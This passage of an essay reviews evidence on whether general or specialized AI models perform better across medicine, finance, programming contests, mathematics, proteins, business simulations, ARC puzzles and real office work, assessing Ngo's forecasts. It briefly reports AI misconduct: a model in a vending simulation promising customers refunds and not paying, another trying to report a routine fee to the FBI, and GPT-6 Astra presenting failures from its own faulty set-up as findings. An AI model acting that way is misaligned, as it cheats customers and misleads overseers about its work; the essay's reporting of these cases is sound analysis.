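Medprompt doesn't change GPT-4's weights, and nothing in it is specific to medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores by 7.1 points on the medical tests and 7.3 on exams in other fields, such as accounting and law, compared with giving the model no examples. But GPT-4 did get task-specific help, because its examples came from each test's practice questions. GPT-4 didn't need that help to match Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA. It scored 86.9% when given the same five examples for every question with reasoning it had written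 itself, compared with 83.8% when clinicians had written the reasoning for Med-PaLM 2.

Later comparisons are more mixed. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on wound photographs they had not seen before. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both ahead of the specialized medical models. Neither version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, beat Gemma 3, its general counterpart. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. UltraMedical understood medical jargon less well than the general version and was more overconfident about it. The two models are the same size, so medical fine-tuning can sometimes do more harm than good.

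In other cases, medical training clearly helped. *MEDSYN* (2026) tested models on complicated clinical cases. In cardiology and respiratory medicine, the medical models averaged 64%, compared with 60% for commercial general models and 46% for open general models about ten times their size. The researchers suspected that medical training had taught the medical models specialized patterns, such as how the trace of a heartbeat relates to events in the heart. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models further on German medical text. The models' win rate against a general model more than three times their size rose by a factor of about 3.5. Medical text is much scarcer on the web in German than in English, so this result fits the finding from transfer experiments that direct practice helps most where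 pretraining covered little.

Hospitals can use general and specialist models together. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with specialist ones on three clinical decision tasks, and the combination did significantly better than either kind alone. Drexler's AI services model would lead us to expect this. These tasks are also closer to medical practice than an exam is. Nori and colleagues warned that GPT-4's exam scores did not show it would be useful in a clinic.

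### Finance

The financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of financial and general text. A few months after BloombergGPT's release, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's published scores with those of GPT-4 and of small models that other researchers had trained for each task.

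| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts about one topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about reports in a conversation | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 used at most 20 examples per task and had no financial fine-tuning, yet it beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. An older general model, GPT-NeoX, matched BloombergGPT there. Li and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 won because it was larger, but their comparison can't separate the effects of size and financial training.

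The small models are better evidence for specialization. The best name-finder was a conditional random field, a simple statistical method that long predates large language models. It scored 83 after training on similar agreements. After training on general text instead, it scored 17, less than half of what GPT-4 scored with no examples. Training on similar agreements let a small system beat much larger ones, but what it learned from one kind of document hardly carried over to another.

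On a separate set of questions about company reports, GPT-4 scored 78% when it reasoned step by step. A model trained for the task scored 69%, and human experts scored 91%.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three models from the same family, which is more informative than comparing models from rival companies. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the first model, o1, to reason before answering. It then adapted o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and called the result o1-ioi. The third model, o3, came later and had more reinforcement learning but no human-designed contest strategy.

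For o1-ioi, OpenAI first gave o1 extra practice at hard programming problems. Engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

1. Split each contest problem into its scored parts and generate 10,000 programs for each part.
2. Run the programs on 256 test inputs that the model has written, and group together the programs that give identical outputs.
3. Score each group, using a learned measure of quality and the number of tests its programs fail.
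4. Submit up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants, starting with the hardest parts.

| System | Rating on the contest site CodeForces | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, extra practice only | 1807 | |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 396 |

A gold medal at the olympiad required about 360 points out of 600. The procedure for choosing o1-ioi's submissions helped, since 50 randomly chosen submissions would have earned about 156 points. But o3 passed the gold threshold with a much simpler method. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. During training, o3 had also learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a second program that was slow but easy to get right, then compared the two programs' outputs.

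This result clearly favors learned strategies over handmade ones, but it is weaker evidence for generalization. OpenAI had trained these models to write and run code, so programming was not new to o3. OpenAI also trained o3 with much more computing power than o1 and tested it on the olympiad problems after the event, whereas o1-ioi competed live.

Handmade strategies can still help weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) combined an open general model, gpt-oss-120b, with a procedure for grouping and ranking programs, much like the one built for o1-ioi. The combination reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*).

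### The mathematical olympiad

General models overtook specialized ones at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) within a year. At the 2024 contest, two specialized DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*, 2024).

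AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning method. It worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People had written few proofs in Lean, so DeepMind trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems into it from ordinary language. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove millions of statements and trained on each verified proof. It kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems it was trying to solve.

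AlphaGeometry 2 was narrower still. It paired a language model trained on artificial geometry problems with a program that works out the logical consequences of a diagram. It solved its contest problem in 19 seconds. But *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) notes that the system failed to solve two past olympiad problems involving techniques, such as inversion, that its developers had not built into the program.

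People also had to translate the 2024 problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the official problems in English and wrote its proofs in English within the 4.5-hour limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. An experimental OpenAI model reached the same level, also working in ordinary language, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026).

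DeepMind had prepared Gemini for the event, though. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that DeepMind gave this version extra reinforcement learning on theorem proving and other reasoning problems, a collection of good solutions, and some hints on how to approach olympiad problems. It was far more general than AlphaGeometry 2, but its gold medal was partly due to this preparation.

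### New theorems in 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody could have trained them on the solutions, so these results are a better test of generalization than old exam questions.

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and solve special cases of another 27%. About 6% of the problems posed were therefore fully solved. The average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech et al. very roughly estimate would cost $100 to $1,000. The problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, and no olympiad system had that range. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to tell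 how much human guidance the others received.

The same month, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, in every dimension. Roughly, the conjecture is that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so at a typical moment they are much less focused than in the worst case. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In the Chinese DoNews report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, 杨 (2026) identifies the key idea as a new auxiliary equation. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version checked in Lean the next day. It announced the proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how hard certain computing problems are.

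The model wrote its proof of local smoothing in ordinary mathematical language as well as in Lean, so in that respect it resembles the general models of 2025 more than AlphaProof, which searched for proofs inside Lean. But we can't tell from the form of the proof how much the model was trained on mathematics, or how much people guided it towards the new equation.

More is known about how Google DeepMind produced its Cohen–Lenstra result. Every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in only one way, but this rule can fail in larger number systems called quadratic fields. The class group of a field measures how badly it fails. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different kinds of class groups occur. One of their predictions is that, for any odd prime *p*, the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields contain on average exactly 2 elements that give the identity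 element (the one that leaves others unchanged) when *p* copies are combined. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved this for *p* = 3 in 1971, and DeepMind's agents proved it for *p* = 5.

The agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, a general model, and were organized by two systems called Cogentic and Aletheia2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) names one human collaborator, the number theorist Carlo Pagano, and reports that Cogentic itself wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*, also credits Cogentic with generating the arguments.

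Some of Cogentic's other results needed less help. Google published six of its papers on 25 November, and they involved no human contribution after the first prompt, according to *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026). The papers covered number theory, cryptography, game theory and computational complexity. One improved on a 1992 result by giving a faster proven method for breaking whole numbers into their prime factors.

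These systems generalized to new theorems and across many branches of mathematics, but it is less clear that they generalized to a new *kind* of task. Developers can give a model almost unlimited practice at proving theorems, because software can check the proofs. An open conjecture may be much harder than anything in that practice, but proving it is still the same kind of task, unlike running a company.

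### Proteins

Protein science is a good example of specialized and general models working together. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from about 170,000 known structures, and in a blind test in 2020 its median accuracy score was 92 out of 100, far ahead of every competitor. Its network was designed around protein structure, so it is about as clear a success for the task-based route as AlphaZero.

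Developers have since applied general models to protein design, which means inventing proteins that do something useful, such as attaching to a particular target. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* news report.

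A model that can do this without having been built for biology has transferred a good deal of knowledge. But specialized models helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. The 11% is therefore a combined result, and it doesn't show how a general model would compare with the best specialized one. To find out, researchers would have to test both on the same targets, and also test GPT-6.2 without the specialized models.

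### Chess, storms and driving

Chess has perfect practice data, and specialized engines are still much better at it than language models. In August 2025, the data science site Kaggle held a chess tournament for general models. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against Grok 4, from the company xAI. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed that o3 was playing at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero beat in 2017, now has a rating of roughly 3,600. The standard rating formula gives the weaker side an expected score of

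1 / (1 + 10^((3600 − 1200)/400)),

or about one point in a million games. (The two ratings come from different scales, so this is only a rough indication.) A newer general model could presumably do much better, and one that can write software could also write a chess engine or simply run Stockfish.

In hurricane forecasting, general language models hardly compete with specialized systems. The news agency AFP reported in November 2026 that DeepMind's specialized weather model can forecast a storm three days ahead about as accurately as earlier models could two days ahead. The meteorologist Michael Lowry compared the model's forecasts with the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center for the season up to early September. He found that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

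The hurricane model also shows that related data can help make up for a shortage of direct examples. When DeepMind introduced the model in 2025, it said the training data included nearly 5,000 storms from 45 years. That is not many more than the roughly 3,600 chief executive tenures at 500 large companies over 50 years. But each storm has a detailed record of its position and wind speed, and the model also learned from decades of worldwide weather data. It needed relatively few hurricanes because it could learn how the atmosphere behaves on ordinary days. Even this very specialized system depended on transfer, though only within weather.

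Self-driving cars are the most important case for Ngo's predictions. Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, drove without anyone at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Many of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the cars drove only in areas the company had prepared for.

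Waymo's cars learned to drive mainly from driving on roads and in simulation. In 2024 the company also described EMMA, a research system made by training Gemini, a general model, on driving data. EMMA could draw on Gemini's knowledge of the world but still needed practice at driving, so it belongs somewhere in the middle of the spectrum between generalization-based and task-based systems.

### Can AI run a business?

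Ngo's main example of a job that would need generalization was chief executive. Nobody has tested whether an AI can run a large company for several years, but researchers have tested AIs running some much smaller businesses.

In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders stock by email and sets prices. No single step is difficult, but the model has to keep making sensible decisions for months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it, but it sold nothing in its worst run. In one run, it treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Models would also misread a delivery date or forget an order, then fail to recover.

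Later models did better. Vending-Bench 2, from November 2025, lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro ended with about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Opus 4.6 also made some of its money dishonestly, for example by promising customers refunds and then not paying them, so a higher balance doesn't always mean better management.

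Real customers were harder to deal with. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, choosing the stock and setting prices to make a profit. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let staff talk it into discounts. It didn't take up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The shop began with about $1,000 and lost more than a fifth of it.

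Anthropic's second report, in December 2025, describes a shop that mostly made money. Newer versions of Claude ran it, with better tools for tracking customers and checking costs. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, to set targets and keep the shopkeeper disciplined. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to the tools and to making the shopkeeper follow set procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before making an offer.

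As far as is publicly known, none of these models had practised running a shop, yet they could do some of the job, which counts in favour of the generalization-based route. But a vending machine is a very small business, and a bad price affects sales within days, whereas a chief executive's strategy takes far longer to judge. Simulated tests may also become weaker evidence. If developers start training models in simulated shops, a high score will reflect practice at the test rather than generalization to it.

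### How have Ngo's forecasts done?

Ngo forecast that the task-based route would be the first to produce superhuman self-driving cars. By the standard of safety, that was right in the areas where Waymo operates. The general models that have come closest to driving also needed driving data. By the time of the 2025 study, Waymo had not met the harder standard of a car that can cope with any road in any country.

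Ngo also thought that task-based training *might* automate most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics, given enough of the right data. The word "might" makes this claim hard to disprove. AlphaProof showed how far direct practice can go in mathematics, but more general systems soon overtook it. In medicine, general models overtook many specialized ones on exams, although medical training still helps in some areas. Law is harder to judge, because an exam covers little of what a lawyer does.

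Which route succeeded in mathematics depends on how we classify systems like Gemini Deep Think. Gemini had a lot of direct practice at proofs, as the task-based route requires, but it had first learned from a very broad collection of data. I think Ngo correctly predicted that practice would be powerful in these fields. The sharp distinction between the two routes has held up less well, since the best systems in mathematics used both.

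The forecast about chief executives remains untested. General models can now run a small shop with little practice, and nobody has trained a good AI company director through direct practice alone. Ngo expected both, but both would also be true if neither route were close to producing an AI chief executive.

Ngo's clearest miss was about the order in which abilities would appear. Ngo said it would be a surprise if a language model became good at code and mathematics before anyone had built an agentic AGI. "Agentic" here refers to six traits that Ngo set out in *AGI safety from first principles*:

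- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by their results.
- Scale: it takes account of effects that are distant or far in the future.
- Coherence: it works in a unified way towards one plan.
- Flexibility: it changes the plan when circumstances change.

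By the middle of 2025, o3 was at the level of the top 0.2% of competitors on CodeForces, and Gemini had earned its olympiad gold. Around the same time, Claude was selling metal cubes at a loss. Surprisingly, the best models could plan and adapt while solving a problem, but they could not stay coherent over months and were far below human level at most kinds of work. Even in November 2026, when the research group Epoch AI tried six newer models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for employees on any task.

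The forecast is partly defensible. These abilities came in large part from reinforcement learning, not from text prediction alone, and this training also made the models more agentic by teaching them to plan, use tools and correct their mistakes. Ngo had also considered something close to what happened, writing that language models might one day answer questions no human could answer while having none of the six traits.

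Ngo's own argument about scarce data implies that AI should become good at code and mathematics early and at running a company late, and that order has held so far.

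## How do models cope with unfamiliar tasks?

AI models can practice code and mathematics almost without limit, so their success in these areas is weak evidence of how they will handle unfamiliar tasks. To test models on tasks they haven't practiced, researchers have invented puzzles and games, changed the rules of familiar tasks, and given models real work from the researchers' own offices. The best models of late 2026 do extremely well on the puzzles and games but noticeably worse on the real work.

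### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce almost any amount of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enough training data. AlphaStar became very skilled at StarCraft through 200 years of play, but we can't infer from this how well it would learn anything else.

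Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

skill × *D* / (*P* + *E*),

and its intelligence is the average over many tasks. *P* stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and *E* for the relevant experience it then gets. *D* is generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that its training doesn't already supply.

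Suppose two systems become equally good at a new card game, with *D* = 0.6 and *P* = 0.1 for both. If one needs 0.2 units of experience and the other needs 0.5, the first scores twice as high. If a third system had trained on that exact game, *D* would be zero and its skill would add nothing to its score.

Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system. Chollet defined the quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. So he built a test that holds priors and experience roughly constant.

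### Solving an ARC puzzle

The test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids that follow an unstated rule. The solver then gets a new "before" grid and must produce the matching "after" grid with every square correct. The rules draw only on ideas that most young children have, such as counting, symmetry and objects that move as a whole. Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 hidden.

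In one public puzzle, every "before" grid is 3 squares by 3 and every "after" grid is 9 by 9. A person might solve it like this:

1. The output is three times as wide and three times as tall, so perhaps each square simply grows into a 3×3 block of its own colour.
2. The examples rule that out, because the blocks aren't solid. Some are empty and others contain a small pattern.
3. The small pattern is the whole original grid. It appears only in blocks whose position matches a coloured square in the original.
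4. For the new grid, the solver therefore copies the grid into each block that matches a coloured square and leaves the rest empty.

If only the top-left and middle squares of the new grid are coloured, the answer has four coloured squares, all on one diagonal, instead of the 18 that the first guess would give.

### How did the scores rise?

Language models' scores on these puzzles took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a summary by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles within a computing limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize is the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

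OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on about 75% of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since Chollet had published those puzzles to teach solvers the format, but by his own definition such training counts as experience. The smaller o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 53% at its medium setting.

The cost per puzzle fell quickly. ARC Prize put the expensive December 2024 run at about $4,500. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64, nearly 390 times cheaper.

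ARC Prize has since added two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) keeps the grids but uses rules that interact or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaces the puzzles with small games. The 2026 scores in this table, in per cent, come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 5 | – | – |
| o3 preview (December 2024) | 75.7–87.5 | – | – |
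| o3 as released (April 2025) | 53 | under 3 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 90.5 | 54.2 | – |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 (September 2026) | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 |

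*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore means that at least two people solved each puzzle, while the average participant solved about 60%. ARC Prize also looks for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. A large gap between human and AI scores on a new test is partly a result of that selection, so it doesn't measure how far AI is behind people in general.

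The released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format and draws on the same basic ideas. Whatever o3 had learned about ARC puzzles therefore did not extend far beyond the easier ones.

Later models may simply have trained on more puzzles of this kind. ARC's files store each colour as a digit, and when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the model matched digits to the right colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. Its training data evidently included ARC material. Such training makes the format familiar to a model, though it doesn't reveal the hidden answers.

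### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of the same name, in which an agent enters a turn-based game without being told the rules or the goal. The agent has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then win. The leading models scored below 1% when the test came out.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so this test is the closest of the three to Chollet's definition. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

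Part of the early failure had little to do with learning ability. OpenAI found that the harness, the software that connects a model to the games, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves as the record of play grew. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarize long histories, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Chollet accepted the change. The Decoder reports that he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

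ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* therefore gives two scores for the next model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features. With those features, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". The rise from 7.8% to 99.95% in the table compares scores from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement for two months.

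Astra turned each game into a compact set of rules. It invented a shorthand for where objects were, what each control did and which moves had to come next. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze game with guards, then added rules for combat and a model of how the guards moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

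With its memory features on and its reasoning set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Many people fall short of that baseline because they use more actions or never finish a game. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Astra cost far more than a person, though. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so $18,817 would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts.

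These results are strong evidence that a general model can learn an unfamiliar game from very little play, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks in general, because every game is deterministic and has a definite goal. ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI, largely for that reason. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, found the result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the key unknown was how robust the ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended work.

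Results from weaker models are a reason for caution. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. A year or two earlier, the ARC-AGI-1 score would have looked like proof that the model could handle unfamiliar tasks in general.

### Specialists can learn ARC too

Chollet designed ARC to reward generalization, but systems built for ARC also do well on it. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network with no pretraining. It trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden, and solved 44% of the public evaluation set. GPT-4o, which was trained on a large part of the web, scored 5%, though on different puzzles. The small network scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

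Scores in ARC Prize's annual contest have also risen. Entries must run offline, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists their computing budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%. The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%.

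Developers can't train a system on hidden puzzles, but they can prepare it for puzzles of that kind by generating thousands of similar grids or building in a useful way of representing them. The 2025 winners, a team from Nvidia, fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on a large collection of artificial puzzles. Their system falls somewhere between the two routes, so the general models are better evidence for generalization. But outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles and games the companies used to train those models.

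### Changing the rules of a familiar task

Researchers can also take a task that models do well and change one rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks, including two-digit addition. In ordinary base-ten arithmetic, 47 + 25 is 72. In base nine, the solver carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over. The solver writes 3, carries 1 and gets 73. Someone who understands carrying has to change only the number at which they carry.

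GPT-4 was almost perfect at arithmetic in base ten and much worse in the other bases. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in 9 and 11, which hardly anybody uses. Simple control questions, such as which number comes next, helped the researchers check whether it had understood the base. It also did worse when Python was changed to count from one instead of zero, and when knights and bishops swapped places at the start of a chess game. But it usually did better than chance, so it had learned something more general than a list of familiar answers.

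Models trained to reason before answering narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks but did not close it. McCoy and colleagues had shown that GPT-4 was good at making an acronym from the first letter of each word but much worse with the second letter. In 2024 they repeated the test on OpenAI's o1, which did far better on such rare versions. But o1's accuracy at decoding a simple cipher ranged from 47% when the hidden message was an unlikely sentence to 92% when it was a likely one.

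Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on planning problems about stacking blocks. An early version of o1 solved 98% of the ordinary problems, but only 53% when the researchers replaced the usual words with misleading ones, such as "attack" for "pick up", without changing the logic. Earlier language models had solved almost none of the reworded problems.

All of these models are now old. A leading model of late 2026 can write and run a few lines of code to add in any base, so the original arithmetic test would reveal little about it. Altered tasks also become less informative once published, because developers can train on them. A sharp drop in score on an altered task shows that part of the skill depended on the usual version, but a steady score tells us less unless we know the model hadn't practised the altered version.

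### Don't people do badly too?

Human skill also depends heavily on familiarity. Chase and Simon found in 1973 that a chess master could rebuild most of a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did little better than a beginner.

Reasoning shows the same pattern. Griggs and Cox (1982) asked students which cards they would have to turn over to check a rule. Almost nobody got it right when the rule was about letters and numbers, but about three quarters did when the rule was that beer drinkers must be over 19, even though the logic was the same. Since people who can reason also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a problem, a similar drop doesn't prove that a system is only reciting.

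The objection is right about first attempts but less convincing about later ones. An adult who makes mistakes in base nine can slow down, use paper and become reliable within an hour. Ngo's argument depends on this kind of improvement, since accountants and executives are not good at their jobs on the first day. A fair comparison would involve giving people and models the same new task, letting both keep trying, and measuring how quickly they improve.

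ARC-AGI-3 is a rough test of this, and Astra beats most people at it. The comparison isn't perfectly even. People see a moving picture while the model reads each frame as text, which presumably favours people. But the model may have practised on more games of this type than any of the human players had.

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI's tests are much closer to a job. Its staff took tasks they do regularly and graded AI output by the standard they apply to each other. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders had a list of requirements for each task, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model.

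The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable and Astra are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so benchmarks did not predict the 17-point difference in useful work.

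Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models scoring 65% may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. The score therefore does not mean that a model can do two thirds of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, whereas a competent researcher would have noticed the faulty set-up.

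Other weaknesses were also matters of judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's house style. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main result. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking their own work.

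The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, as Marcus had expected. But research articles and charts are common on the web, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the results. The tasks are hard mainly because nobody can specify in advance everything that makes the result good. The study is small and measures one organization's standards. It does show rapid improvement on easier tasks, since Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test after Fable 5.1 started getting it right most of the time.

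*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a related open-ended test, in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is harsh, because the human technique was a published success and most human research ideas fail too. Still, although models have solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, this evidently hasn't made them equally good at finding new machine learning methods.

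### How much experience do people and models need?

AI systems that learn from scratch have usually needed far more practice than people. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN program played each Atari game for the equivalent of about 38 days, while the professional tester used for comparison practised for about two hours. But by 2021, a program called EfficientZero could match human scores on a typical Atari game after two hours of play, although it had to learn each game separately.

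The gap is larger in driving. British learners typically have about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice, perhaps 1,500 miles in all. Waymo's cars had driven 20 million miles on public roads by early 2020, more than 13,000 times as far, before the company opened its driverless service to the general public. The comparison is imperfect, because Waymo wanted a car much safer than a new driver and the learner has already spent 17 years finding out how people and objects move.

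Language models turn this comparison around. They start with vastly more text than any child hears, as Pinker pointed out, but may then need very little practice at a particular task. Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in about half as many actions as people, and GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after its training data ended. (The original game was in the training data, so much of the sequel would have been familiar.)

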